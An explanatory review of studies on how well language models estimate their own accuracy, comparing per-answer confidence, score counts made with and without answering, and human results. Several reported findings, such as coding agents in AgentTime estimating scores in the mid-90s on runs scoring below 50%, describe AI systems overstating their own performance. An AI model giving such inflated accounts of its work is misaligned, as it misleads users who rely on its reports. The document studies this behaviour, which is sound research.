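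The researchers also rescaled the ratings and compared them with accuracy. Effort ratings implied lower accuracy than confidence ratings did and came closer to actual accuracy on average, especially on hard tasks. However, this is weak evidence that effort forecasts a score better. An effort rating of 6 out of 10 doesn't correspond to any particular chance of success, so the result depends on the conversion. The six main models also got only 27% to 52% of the hard tasks right, which favors any rating that tends to fall near the middle of its scale. Effort ratings did contain information about which responses were correct, but converting them into a percentage would require marked answers.

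Some of this information is available before the model answers. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 could skip hard questions, it correctly answered 32% of the questions it attempted. This rose to 35% when it first considered its confidence and to 39% when it considered the effort required. The benefit was much smaller for most other models, and Llama 3.3 did slightly worse with effort than with confidence.

### Correcting the average with marked answers

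If mean confidence is usually too high, one remedy is to grade a small random sample of the answers, measure how far mean confidence exceeds accuracy in that sample, and subtract the difference from the mean confidence for the whole batch.

Suppose a model has answered 2,000 questions with a mean confidence of 90%. A researcher marks 100 of the answers, chosen at random, and finds that 72 are right. The mean confidence in those 100 answers is 91%, which is 19 points higher than their accuracy. Subtracting 19 points from the mean confidence in all 2,000 answers gives a corrected accuracy forecast of 71%.

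In symbols, let $\bar{c}$ be the mean confidence over the whole batch, and let the sum run over the $n$ marked answers. Then

$$\text{corrected forecast} = \bar{c} - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i - y_i), \qquad \text{standard error} \approx \frac{s_d}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $s_d$ is the standard deviation of the differences $c_i - y_i$. If $s_d$ is 0.44 in the example, the standard error is 4.4 points. The 95% margin of error is about twice that, so the true accuracy is probably between 62% and 80%. Halving the margin would take 400 marked answers.

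The researcher could also ignore the confidences and report that 72% of the marked answers were right. That estimate has a standard error of 4.5 points, so the correction has gained almost nothing. To see when it gains more, write the variance of the differences as

$$s_d^2 = \text{Var}(y) + \text{Var}(c) - 2\,\text{Cov}(c, y).$$

The corrected forecast is more precise than the marked accuracy only if $\text{Cov}(c,y)$ is more than half of $\text{Var}(c)$, which means that accuracy has to rise by more than half a point, on average, for each extra point of confidence.

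GPT-4o easily met this condition on Sun and colleagues' questions, where accuracy rose by about 2.6 points for each point of confidence. But its confidences were so close together that they contained little information. The standard deviation of the differences was 0.470, compared with 0.483 for the marks alone. With 100 marked answers, the correction would have reduced the standard error only from 4.8 to 4.7 points.

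DeepSeek Flash's confidence was more useful on the 99 trivia questions. The average squared difference between its confidence and the marks was 0.042, while the variance of the marks was 0.083. A correction based on its confidence would therefore have been about as precise as marking twice as many answers. This estimate is rough because the model made only nine errors.

Marking mistakes also carry over into the corrected forecast, and marking more answers in the same way doesn't reduce them. In that study, an automatic comparison with the answer key marked several correct answers wrong, such as "Hazell" where the key had "James Hazell". After the researchers checked the supposed errors by hand, measured accuracy rose by about 4 points for DeepSeek Flash and 3 for Claude Sonnet 5.

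### Why the correction can fail on a new task

A correction would save more work if researchers could measure it once and use it on later tasks without marking more answers, but the overestimation would have to stay about the same. It varied in Michael and colleagues' results for GPT-4o. The model's mean confidence was 8.0 points too high on BoolQ, and the last column below shows the error on other sets after subtracting those 8.0 points.

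| New question set | Mean item confidence (%) | Accuracy (%) | Error before correction (points) | Error after correction (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 92.0 | 96.9 | −4.9 | −12.9 |
| SAT-EN | 79.4 | 93.1 | −13.7 | −21.6 |
| LifeEval | 59.8 | 54.6 | +5.2 | −2.7 |
| LSAT-AR | 85.6 | 36.1 | +49.5 | +41.6 |

The correction made the forecasts for SciQ and SAT-EN worse because GPT-4o was already underconfident on those sets. It improved the forecasts for the other two, but the average absolute error over all four rose from 18 to 20 points. A more elaborate formula wouldn't necessarily do better. GPT-4o was more confident on LSAT-AR than on SAT-EN, although its accuracy on LSAT-AR was 57 points lower. Any formula that turns higher mean confidence into a higher forecast would therefore rank these two sets in the wrong order.

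The correction can fail even when the questions stay the same. In another experiment by Liu and colleagues, four models answered TriviaQA questions with the help of a document. On average, they got 85% right when the document was correct and 33% when the researchers had replaced the right answer in it with a false one. After answering, the models were more confident with the correct document than with the altered one in only 20% of cases. Confidence in one answer can fall by at most 100 points, so mean confidence can have fallen by at most about 20 points, while accuracy fell by 52. A correction measured with correct documents would therefore have been wrong by more than 30 points with altered ones.

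The same problem arises if the prompt or the model changes, since both affect how far confidence is from accuracy. Marking a few random answers from the new task is safer. For GPT-4o on LSAT-AR, marking 25 answers would have given a large standard error, about 10 points, but would still have shown that a forecast of 86% was about 50 points too high.

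## Language models asked both ways about the same questions

Since the 1980s, psychologists have asked people both to estimate their scores and to rate their confidence in each answer. For language models, the main comparison is a mid-2025 study by Xu and colleagues. When a model had just answered the questions, its estimate of how many it got right was usually within a few points of its average confidence, whereas the gap in people is typically 15 to 20 points. When the model estimated its score without answering the questions, its estimates were clearly lower, and more accurate on hard questions.

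### Three prompts and two changes

The researchers used nine sets of multiple-choice questions, covering physics, chemistry and biology at three levels each. The high-school and college questions came from MMLU, and the expert questions came from GPQA, a benchmark written by people who have or are pursuing a PhD. The reported percentages are consistent with sets of 70 to 310 questions, about 1,430 in all. The three main models were GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, all released in the first half of 2024.

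Three of the prompts matter here:

- For item confidence, the model answered each question and stated its confidence in that answer. The paper calls this the "vanilla" method.
- For a count after answering, the model answered ten questions and then estimated how many it had got right. The paper calls this "quiz-like".
- For a count without answering, the model read ten questions and had to "estimate how many you can answer correctly (choose a number from 0-10)". It answered the same questions in a separate prompt, giving only the letters, and the researchers compared the count with those answers. They named this Answer-Free Confidence Estimation, or AFCE.

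The second prompt differs from the first in asking for a count. The third also leaves out the answers. Laid out as a grid, the design has an empty cell:

| | Answers in the same prompt | No answers in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in each answer | vanilla | not tested |
| One count for ten questions | quiz-like | AFCE |

The prompts also differ in smaller ways. The first prompt is worded for a single question, while both count prompts show ten questions together. The answer-free prompt is about what the model "can" answer rather than what it did answer, and it also includes the scale and an instruction not to explain.

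### Asking for a count after answering

Xu and colleagues measured accuracy of the forecasts with the expected calibration error (ECE). They also tested four other models from 2023 and 2024. The table averages each model's ECE over the nine sets, in percentage points:

| Model | Item confidence | Count after answering | Answer-free count |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23.2 | 17.9 | 13.2 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 33.2 | 38.7 | 13.8 |
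| Llama 3 70B | 27.0 | 24.7 | 14.5 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 25.8 | 26.3 | 22.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 34.9 | 37.8 | 27.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 42.1 | 39.4 | 29.9 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 37.4 | 53.9 | 30.8 |

All seven models had the lowest error when they estimated their number of correct answers without first answering the questions. Estimating the number after answering was more accurate than averaging their confidence in each answer for three models and less accurate for four. For Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, most or all of the improvement over averaging came from leaving out the answers. GPT-4o's error fell by about 5 points when it estimated the number after answering instead of rating each answer, and by about 5 more when it didn't answer first.

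The averages for GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet differ from those in the paper because the paper appears to have swapped the two models in its column of averages. The text gives 58.4% as the reduction in GPT-4o's average ECE with the answer-free method compared with the vanilla prompt. However, GPT-4o's nine entries give a reduction of 43%, and Claude's give 58.4%. The mistake is in both the preprint and the published version.

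ECE doesn't show which forecast is higher, so it can't answer the question that the experiments on people asked. For the four extra models, though, the paper also reports the average forecasts. The next table averages them over the nine sets, with overestimation in parentheses:

| Model | Mean item confidence (%) | Count after answering (%) | Answer-free count (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 90B | 87.8 (+24.0) | 86.8 (+26.2) | 79.4 (+19.5) |
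| Llama 3 8B | 83.0 (+34.7) | 83.0 (+37.8) | 72.2 (+26.2) |
| Gemma 2 9B | 98.6 (+42.0) | 96.1 (+39.4) | 84.4 (+27.8) |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 89.3 (+37.1) | 86.3 (+53.9) | 81.6 (+30.6) |

(One entry needed a correction. The paper gives Llama 3.2 90B an average count of 93.3% on expert biology, with 47.1% accuracy and an ECE of 37.1, which is impossible because the ECE would have to be at least 46.2. The table assumes that the count was 84.3%, which fits.)

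The confidence-frequency gap after answering was between 0 and 3 points for these four models, so the count was nearly the same forecast as the mean and just as inaccurate. Mixtral's count looks much worse because its accuracy fell from 52% under the item-confidence prompt to 32% under the count prompt. On high-school biology, its accuracy fell from 83% to 25%, the level expected from random guessing among four options. A failure to follow the answer format seems a more likely cause than a loss of knowledge.

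The paper doesn't report mean item confidence for the three main models on these sets, but it can be estimated from the ECE. On hard questions, the models were too confident in nearly every bin, so adding the ECE to the accuracy gives roughly their mean confidence. On the seven sets other than high-school and college biology, this estimate is about 8 points above the model's count for GPT-4o, 4 points above it for Llama 3 70B and 4 points below it for Claude 3 Sonnet. GPT-4o therefore behaved a little like the people in the earlier experiments.

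Some of Claude's counts were about as wrong as possible. On high-school physics, it got 42.7% of the questions right, and its counts had an ECE of 56.0 points. Replying "10" to every prompt would have given an ECE of 57.3, so Claude must have claimed almost every time that nearly all the answers were right.

### Leaving out the answers

Without answers in the prompt, the average count fell by 12 points for Gemma, 11 for Llama 3 8B, 7 for Llama 3.2 90B and 5 for both Mixtral and GPT-4o. These averages hide a large difference between the easier and harder questions. For GPT-4o, the count fell by only about 1 point on the six MMLU sets but by 13 points on the three GPQA sets:

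| GPT-4o on expert questions | Count after answering (%) | Accuracy (%) | Answer-free count (%) | Accuracy in the separate prompt (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 70.6 | 40.6 | 57.8 | 41.1 |
| Chemistry | 69.4 | 38.9 | 51.1 | 37.8 |
| Biology | 80.0 | 58.6 | 72.9 | 65.7 |

In biology, half of the apparent improvement comes from more accurate answers. GPT-4o's count fell by 7 points, but its accuracy also happened to be 7 points higher in the separate prompt, a difference of only five questions out of 70.

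A forecast that is lower everywhere would also have helped on these tests, since the models were too confident on most of them. A better forecast should fall more when the questions are harder. The next table shows how many points each forecast fell, on average, from the six MMLU sets to the three GPQA sets:

| Model | Mean item confidence | Count after answering | Answer-free count | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
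| GPT-4o | not reported | 18 | 29 | 31 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 8 | 6 | 2 | 30 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2 | 0 | 17 | 21 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1 | 1 | 10 | 31 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 5 | −1 | 16 | 23 |

For four of the five models, the answer-free count reflected the greater difficulty of the GPQA questions much better. GPT-4o's count fell almost as much as its accuracy, so it was too high by similar amounts on both benchmarks, 11 points on MMLU and 12 on GPQA. Subtracting the MMLU error from its GPQA count would have predicted its average score on GPQA almost exactly. The same kind of correction failed for GPT-4o's mean item confidence in the tests by Michael and colleagues, although those tests used different questions.

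Llama 3.2 90B is the exception. Its answer-free count averaged exactly 80.0% on seven of the nine sets, so it almost certainly replied "8" every time, while its accuracy on those sets ranged from 33% to 95%. Forecasting 80% for everything requires no knowledge of the questions. This forecast had the lowest average error of the model's three only because the other two forecasts were even higher.

The three smaller models' counts may also have reflected little more than which benchmark the questions came from. GPQA questions often look hard, with long set-ups and specialist terms, and a model could lower its count for that reason without any ability to tell which questions it will get right. Within MMLU, Gemma's accuracy ranged from 49% to 88%, but its answer-free count stayed between 86% and 90%. Llama 3 8B's count varied by 8 points while its accuracy varied by 35, and Mixtral's count varied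 by 9 points while its accuracy varied by 44. GPT-4o did better within MMLU, with counts from 78% to 99% and accuracy from 57% to 95%.

### Easy questions and a better way to ask for confidence

The answer-free count did worse on the two biology sets from MMLU, where the three main models got roughly 90% right. Averaged over those models and both sets, the ECE was 2.8 points for item confidence, 7.1 for the count after answering and 10.9 for the answer-free count. On college biology, Llama 3 70B got 90% right and its answer-free count had an ECE of 17.1. Forecasts can't exceed 100%, so overestimation can account for at most 10 of those points, and the rest must come from counts that were too low.

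Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their method may cause underconfidence on easy tasks. An earlier workshop abstract that introduced the method, *Mitigating Overconfidence in Large Language Models*, described larger models as underestimating themselves on simple tasks and small models as overconfident at every level. GPT-4o doesn't fit this description well, because both its counts after answering and its answer-free counts were above its accuracy on all nine sets.

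A "top-k" prompt, which asked the model for its best guesses and the probability that each was right, also removed a lot of the error. It lowered Claude 3 Sonnet's average ECE from 33.2 to 16.3, close to the 13.8 of its answer-free count. Llama 3 70B went from 27.0 to 17.2, but GPT-4o improved only from 23.2 to 21.7. So two of the three main models got most of the advantage over the vanilla prompt without being asked for a count or leaving out the answers. A model that lists several options has to divide its confidence between them, which probably makes it harder to give the first one 95%.

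Even the best forecast, GPT-4o's answer-free count, missed the model's actual accuracy by 11.6 points on average. Estimating accuracy by marking about eight randomly chosen answers from each set would have given about the same average error.

### Questions without listed options

Xu and colleagues also gave GPT-4o 100 open-ended questions from each of two other benchmarks. NaturalQuestions contains questions that people typed into Google, and SimpleQA contains short factual questions that are hard for language models.

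| Questions | Forecast | Accuracy (%) | Forecast value (%) | Overestimation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NaturalQuestions | Mean item confidence | 74 | 77.2 | +3.2 |
| | Count after answering | 74 | 78 | +4 |
| | Answer-free count | 74 | 75 | +1 |
| SimpleQA | Mean item confidence | 31 | 87 | +56 |
| | Count after answering | 36 | 78 | +42 |
| | Answer-free count | 36 | 25 | −11 |

On NaturalQuestions, all three forecasts were close to the true score, so the choice of prompt made little difference. On SimpleQA, GPT-4o's estimate of how many questions it would get right was 9 points below its average confidence in individual answers when it had answered the questions first, and 62 points below when it had not. The estimate made without answering was too low, but it was still by far the most accurate of the three.

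The paper reports an ECE of 6 points for the answer-free count on SimpleQA. This can't be right if the forecast was 25% and the accuracy was 36%, because the ECE would then be at least 11 points. The published version has the same figure and doesn't show which of the three numbers is wrong.

Lucky guesses are rare on open-ended questions, so forgetting them, which is one explanation for people's low counts, can't explain much here. GPT-4o still had a gap on SimpleQA after answering the questions, and a very large one when it didn't answer them. Obscure questions may look obscure to the model only until it has written a plausible name or date next to each one. This is a small test, though, with only one model and ten counts per benchmark.

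### Five questions, and a different order

The researchers repeated the GPT-4o experiment with five questions per prompt, and again with ten questions in a random order. They reported no substantial difference in either case. Averaging over the nine sets supports this for the order but not for the number of questions:

| Questions in the prompt | Count after answering (%) | Overestimation (points) | Answer-free count (%) | Overestimation (points) |
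|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten, original order | 85.1 | +17.3 | 80.1 | +11.6 |
| Ten, random order | 84.8 | +17.1 | 80.0 | +11.6 |
| Five | 91.5 | +23.0 | 83.8 | +16.1 |

With five questions instead of ten, GPT-4o overestimated its number of correct answers by 6 more points when it answered first and 5 more points when it didn't. Its estimates were still better when it didn't answer first, but their average ECE rose from 13.2 to 17.2, close to the 17.9 for ten questions when it did. Using five questions instead of ten therefore made about as much difference as having GPT-4o answer first.

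The gap between GPT-4o's count and its item confidence also disappeared. On the seven harder sets, its count after answering rose from 81% with ten questions to 89% with five, which matched its mean item confidence of about 89%, again estimated from the ECE. People's counts also moved toward their mean confidence when each count covered fewer questions.

The coarser scale could explain this even if the model judges each answer the same way. Suppose a model gives each answer an 85% chance of being right, the answers are independent, and the model reports the most likely number of correct answers. That number is 9 for ten questions, or 90%, and 5 for five questions, or 100%.

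Changing the order made little difference to the averages, but results for single sets moved by up to 7 points. The ECE of the answer-free count fell from 21 to 14 on college chemistry and from 17 to 11 on college physics, but rose from 10 to about 16 on expert biology. Each of these sets produced only seven or ten counts, so a difference of 5 points between two methods on one set is weak evidence that either is better. Patterns that appear across several sets and models are more reliable.

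Showing a model several questions at once may also change its confidence in each answer. *Batch-of-Thought* (2026) reported that GPT-4o was better calibrated when it worked on questions in batches, and the result held when the researchers changed the bins and used other measures of error. If this happens in general, part of the difference between the vanilla and quiz-like prompts could come from seeing ten questions together, whether or not the model has to count.

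### The missing condition

The design lacks a condition in which the model gives its confidence on each question without answering it. A researcher could add one by showing GPT-4o the same questions and asking only for its chance of getting each one right. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) has a suitable prompt, which tells the model not to solve the problem and to "simply reflect on your confidence of solving the problem". *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026) uses another, which puts the words "Accuracy prediction:" after the question and its options, where the answer would normally go.

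On the seven harder sets, GPT-4o's mean item confidence was about 89% with answers, and its count without answers averaged 75%. If its item confidence without answers also averaged about 75%, leaving out the answers would be enough to lower the forecast, and asking for a count would add nothing. If it stayed near 89%, the lower forecast would depend on both asking for a count and leaving out the answers. The existing data can't distinguish these cases, but they show that asking for a count had a small and inconsistent effect when the model answered first, and that leaving out the answers lowered the count.

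Studies of models' confidence on individual questions give some reason to doubt that leaving out the answers is enough to prevent overconfidence. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families for their chance of success on each of 1,140 Python programming tasks before they attempted any. Every model's average estimate was higher than its actual success rate. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) compared confidence before and after answering, with 1,800 samples in each subject area. Confidence after answering was better calibrated in nearly all settings, and it also separated right answers from wrong ones better. The improvements were mostly modest, with the largest in mathematics.

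Answering first seems to help item confidence a little, whereas Xu and colleagues found that it made counts less accurate. The difference could come from asking for a count or from the task. Working through a mathematics problem may reveal that a model is stuck, which is a good reason for it to lower its confidence. Writing only the letter "C" provides much less information. Settling this would require the same models to give both kinds of forecast, with and without written reasoning.

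### Why answering might raise the count

Xu and colleagues proposed that answering and estimating confidence involve different mechanisms, and that answering interferes with estimating. In their view, producing facts dominates the model's reasoning, so the model defaults to a standard confidence level however hard the questions are. They proposed that when the model doesn't have to answer, it can use all its reasoning for the estimate. They also suggested that leaving out the answers may prevent "overthinking". They didn't test these ideas, which they left for later work.

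The idea of a standard confidence level fits some of the results. Gemma's item confidence was between 97% and 100% on every set, while its answer-free counts changed on the harder benchmark. But Llama 3.2 90B's item confidence fell by 8 points on the expert questions, and its answer-free count hardly changed from 80%. If the models answered with single letters, as they did in the separate answering prompt, there would have been very little thinking to leave out, so overthinking seems an unlikely cause.

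Evidence from inside other models also fits poorly with the idea that answering interferes with the estimate. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (2026) studied Gemma 3 27B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Magistral Small 24B by altering or blocking parts of their internal computation. These models assessed their answers automatically as part of producing them. They gathered information about confidence from the words of the answer, stored it at the first position after the answer, and retrieved it when they had to state a number. The stored information also predicted stated confidence better than token probabilities alone did.

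If counts work in a similar way, a model that has answered ten questions could have ten stored assessments. A count based on them would be close to its average confidence, which is what Xu and colleagues found for most models. A model that hasn't answered would have to judge from the questions alone. This would explain why counts made before and after answering differ, but the 2026 experiments looked only at confidence in single answers, so extending their findings to counts is a guess.

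*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* found that models also tend to be more confident in an answer when it appears as their own. For the same reason, a model might give a higher count after answering ten questions. A researcher could test this by showing the model its ten answers as though a user had written them, then asking how many are right. If the count falls to what the model gives when it sees no answers, the increase would come from the answers appearing to be its own, not from the effort of producing them.

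A difference in information is a weaker explanation. *CALIBER* (2026) points out that confidence before answering concerns the chance of solving a problem, while confidence afterward concerns one particular answer, when the model can also see the reasoning behind it. But new information doesn't easily explain a shift in the same direction across many question sets, and GPT-4o's count was higher after answering than before on six of the nine sets.

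### Counts that follow a description

Other tests in the same paper suggest that the answer-free count partly reflects the role a model is told to play. Xu and colleagues asked the models to act as, for example, an expert, a layman or a randomly chosen person. The models gave high estimates as experts and low estimates as laymen, but the accuracy of their answers stayed about the same. The paper treats this as a bias in the models' confidence.

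The prompts make that conclusion doubtful. To answer the questions, the model was told "You are a" followed by the role, but to estimate the score, it was given a description of a person called A and asked how many questions A could answer. A low estimate for a layman is reasonable, since most laymen would do badly on graduate-level physics. But the answers came from a language model that still had its knowledge of physics when told to play a layman, so its score is the wrong one to compare with an estimate about A.

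A further test is more informative because the prompt addressed the model as "you" both times. It assigned the model a race, gender and age group, then asked how many questions it could answer. Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B underestimated their scores for every group, though without a role they had usually overestimated their scores on hard questions. Their accuracy changed little. GPT-4o's estimates varied much less between groups. For at least the first two models, a short description of the test-taker changed the estimates, which fits the idea that models base them on beliefs about how a certain kind of test-taker performs.

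### Tests on newer models

All seven models in the comparison are now more than two years old, and no study from 2026 appears to have repeated it with current ones. Repeating it would be harder with models built to reason at length, because they may work out the answers privately before they reply, even when the prompt is meant to be "answer-free". *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* excluded such models or switched off their reasoning for this reason.

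The closest recent evidence is from programming. After each task in the ProgramBench benchmark, *AgentTime* (October 2026) asked models to estimate their score on the task's hidden tests. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 both overestimated by an average of 20 percentage points. They often predicted a score near 80% even when the true score was much lower, and their estimates had little correlation with their true scores.

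The newer GPT-5.6 Sol, which gave its estimates in a separate turn after finishing the work, also consistently overestimated its scores. It estimated scores in the mid-90s on several runs that scored below 50%. On a task involving the source code of the programming language PHP, two models recognized that the work had gone badly but still guessed about 70%, when their true scores were 7% and 14.5%. Asking for a single overall score didn't prevent overconfidence in this study. However, the models weren't asked how likely they were to pass each hidden test, so the study can't show whether averaging those confidences would have produced even higher estimates.

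Current models can also estimate accuracy directly from a handful of questions, without answering them. *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems* (November 2026) gave models eight sample questions from a benchmark and asked how accurate a named AI system would be. The models tested included GPT-6.2 Sol, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Opus 5.5, and they put most pairs of systems in the right order. For Claude, nearly all of this ability came from knowing the system's name, since the sample questions were the same for every system. The models did worse on systems released after their training data ended, but still better than a ranking by release date.

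These estimates were about other systems, but they show what kind of evidence an answer-free estimate can use. A model that knows which system it is could base its estimate on published results for similar systems, much as a person would use past quiz scores. The answer-free prompt from 2025 didn't name the model or mention its past results.

It is less clear whether models know anything special about themselves. *Strangers to Themselves* (September 2026) had models predict how often they would show certain behaviors, which is a different task from predicting a test score. Their predictions had a correlation of only 0.04 with the true rates when they read an abstract description of the evaluation, 0.19 when they saw their own measured history, and 0.24 when they saw the exact questions. Seeing the questions may also have helped GPT-4o on the expert sets. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, made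 better predictions from the same histories, with a correlation of 0.28, so the models had no advantage in predicting their own behavior from the record.

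## Language models and people estimating their scores before and after a test

In the tests by Xu and colleagues, a model that estimated its score without answering had already read the questions. Cash and colleagues asked people and chatbots for estimates before the test, when they had seen only a few practice questions, and again afterward. People's average estimate fell each time, while most of the chatbots' estimates rose. The chatbots' estimates were also a poor guide to which chatbot would score highest.

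The researchers ran five studies between late 2023 and early 2025. In all of them, participants rated their confidence in each answer and then estimated how many they had got right. In the last three, participants also did a practice round with feedback and estimated their score before the test. The researchers typed the prompts into the ordinary chat interfaces, using the best free version of each chatbot at the time.

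### Football games and the Oscars

The first two studies were about events that hadn't happened yet. In each of ten weeks, about 50 new people predicted the winners of that week's 12 to 16 American football games. ChatGPT-3.5 and Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, each did this once a week.

| Football predictions | Correct (%) | Estimated correct (%) | Average miss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (502) | 60.6 | 58.7 | 15.7 |
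| ChatGPT-3.5 (9 weeks) | 66.4 | 67.1 | 9.4 |
| Bard (10 weeks) | 56.7 | 65.7 | 11.2 |

ChatGPT's average miss was significantly smaller than people's, and about as small as possible. Even a forecaster who knew that ChatGPT would get 66% right in the long run would miss by about 10 points in a week with 15 games. ChatGPT gave almost the same estimate every week, which worked well because the games were so unpredictable. People's estimates were nearly right on average but varied much more, so the typical person missed by more. Nine weeks is too few to say much else about ChatGPT. Bard's 9-point overestimation was borderline statistically significant.

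The day before the 2024 Oscars, 106 people picked winners in nine categories with five nominees each. ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Ultra each did the same task 15 times. On average, people estimated that they would get 4.29 picks right and got 3.65. ChatGPT's average estimate was 5.83 and its average score was 5.20, while Gemini's estimate and score both averaged 6.13.

Gemini's perfect match is less impressive than it looks because all 15 runs covered the same nine awards. If one award that Gemini picked correctly every time had gone to another nominee, its average score would have dropped to 5.13 out of nine, and it would have looked overconfident by 11 percentage points.

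### Drawings, trivia and an unnamed university

In the third study, 164 people played a game like Pictionary, as did ChatGPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Flash in 30 runs each. They saw 25 quick sketches by one of five amateur artists and guessed what each showed. After five practice sketches, they predicted their score on the other 20.

The fourth study was the trivia test with 22 two-option questions. One asked whether more or fewer than 75 baseball players had hit exactly one home run in the 2024 season (69 had). The researchers chose questions like this because looking up the answer would take several steps.

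The fifth study used 30 questions about an unnamed university, such as whether its women's basketball team had better grades than the men's team. Most of the data had never been public. Participants answered in three rounds of ten, with a separate estimate for each round, and the table below adds the rounds together. The trivia and university studies each had 110 people and 100 runs of each chatbot.

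The numbers in parentheses show overestimation in percentage points.

| | Correct | Estimate before | Estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Drawings (of 20)** | | | |
| People | 12.38 | 13.10 (+4) | 12.87 (+2) |
| ChatGPT-4 | 12.50 | 13.23 (+4) | 16.07 (+18) |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.93 | 10.03 (+46) | 14.40 (+67) |
| **Trivia (of 22)** | | | |
| People | 11.52 | 11.15 (−2) | 9.69 (−8) |
| GPT-4o | 13.81 | 17.14 (+15) | 17.21 (+15) |
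| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 9.82 | 14.76 (+22) | 16.47 (+30) |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 16.16 | 14.11 (−9) | 15.06 (−5) |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 13.16 | 14.76 (+7) | 13.69 (+2) |
| **University (of 30)** | | | |
| People | 15.45 | 17.96 (+8) | 16.72 (+4) |
| GPT-4o | 16.30 | 22.69 (+21) | 22.92 (+22) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 16.68 | 17.75 (+4) | 20.24 (+12) |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 19.28 | 18.94 (−1) | 20.26 (+3) |
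| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 14.10 | 18.04 (+13) | 17.48 (+11) |

The chatbots' average estimate was higher after the test in eight of the ten comparisons, although GPT-4o's barely changed. Both exceptions were from Haiku. This fits what Xu and colleagues found when they compared counts with and without answering, even though the chatbots here made their first estimate before seeing the questions.

Gemini's result in the drawing game is the most extreme. It recognized fewer than one drawing in 20, but afterwards estimated its score at more than 14. Even its first estimate of 10 is hard to justify, because it had already received feedback on five practice drawings. If those were as hard for it as the rest, it would have missed all five in about four runs out of five. Someone with no prior idea of their success rate who missed all five would expect to get about 3 of the next 20.

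Many of the trivia and university questions were close to guesswork for everyone. People got 52% right on both tests, and guessing would have given 50%. Gemini scored below 50% on trivia, and Haiku did on the university questions. On tests this hard, forecasting that every chatbot would get half the questions right comes closer to their scores than their own estimates do. On trivia, that forecast misses the four chatbots' average scores by 2.8 questions on average, compared with 3.0 for their estimates before the test and 2.9 for those after it. On the university questions, it misses by 2.0, compared with 2.9 and 3.6.

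### Choosing a chatbot by its own estimate

Claude Sonnet scored highest of the four chatbots on the trivia test, after giving the lowest estimate beforehand. GPT-4o gave the highest estimate both before and after each test. A user who picked the chatbot with the highest estimate would have chosen GPT-4o and got about two fewer right answers than with Sonnet on trivia, and three fewer on the university questions.

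The results of the other comparisons were no better. Four chatbots make six pairs, so two tests with two estimates each give 24 comparisons. The higher-scoring chatbot gave the higher estimate in 12 and the lower one in 11, with one tie, which is about what chance would produce. In the drawing game, ChatGPT-4 scored 58 percentage points higher than Gemini, but its estimate was only 16 points higher before the game and 8 points higher after it.

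Each chatbot's predicted score seems to have depended little on the test. Before the test, GPT-4o predicted 78% on trivia and 76% on the university questions, while the two versions of Sonnet predicted 64% and 63%. A user who knew a chatbot's error on one test could therefore correct its prediction for another. Subtracting GPT-4o's 15-point error on trivia from its prediction for the university questions would have cut the error from 21 points to 6. The two tests were very similar, though, and a user would need marked answers to work out the correction.

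*Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) compares six models' average confidence with their accuracy on multiple-choice questions about 37 programming languages. The weaker models overestimated their accuracy the most, which resembles the Dunning-Kruger effect, the tendency of less competent people to overestimate themselves more. Models also overestimated their accuracy more for rare languages, such as COBOL, than for common ones.

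This could happen without anything like human psychology, because if all models state similar confidence, the least accurate one will overestimate the most. The paper also suggests that the strongest models may be underconfident, but it bases this on a score built from the models' choices about which of two questions they were surer of. The researchers rescaled that score to run from 0 to 1, so it can't be meaningfully compared with a percentage of correct answers. The paper's statistics for differences between models are also doubtful, because they are identical to those for the 37 languages and include a p-value far too small for a sample of six.

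### Confidence in single answers

Cash and colleagues used the estimated totals to measure calibration. In the last three of their five studies, they also averaged confidence in the answers to each question, to see whether people and chatbots were overconfident on the same questions. In all five, they used the AUROC to check whether confidence was higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

The AUROC is named for the way researchers calculate it. They pick a threshold, such as 90% confidence, and find what share of the right answers and what share of the wrong answers reach it. In the opening example, three of the six right answers and one of the four wrong answers do. They repeat this for every threshold and plot each result as a point, with the share of wrong answers on the horizontal axis and the share of right answers on the vertical. The AUROC is the area under the line that joins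 the points. If confidence is unrelated to correctness, the two shares rise at the same rate as the threshold falls, and the area is 0.5.

| AUROC, all answers pooled | People | ChatGPT | Bard or Gemini | Claude Sonnet | Claude Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Football | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.60 | – | – |
| Oscars | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.58 | – | – |
| Drawings | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.74 | – | – |
| Trivia | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.48 |
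| University | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.54 |

Everyone, including Gemini, was fairly good at judging which drawings they had recognized. Gemini's confidence was usually higher for the few drawings it recognized than for the others, although its estimate of the total was 67 points too high. The margin of error is wide because Gemini recognized only about 28 drawings across all 30 runs. On trivia, Haiku had the most accurate estimate of its total after the test but the lowest AUROC. A chatbot could therefore do well at either estimating its total or identifying its own mistakes without doing well at the other.

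The paper also calculates a separate AUROC for each person or run and averages them. These averages tend to be higher than the pooled figures, such as 0.62 instead of 0.52 for people predicting football. Pooling can lower the AUROC by mixing cautious people with bold ones, but the software may also have raised the averages. By default, the package the researchers used reverses the scale for anyone whose median confidence was higher on wrong answers than on right ones. With that setting, even random ratings of 15 games would average roughly 0.6. If the researchers left it on, the pooled figures are safer to rely on.

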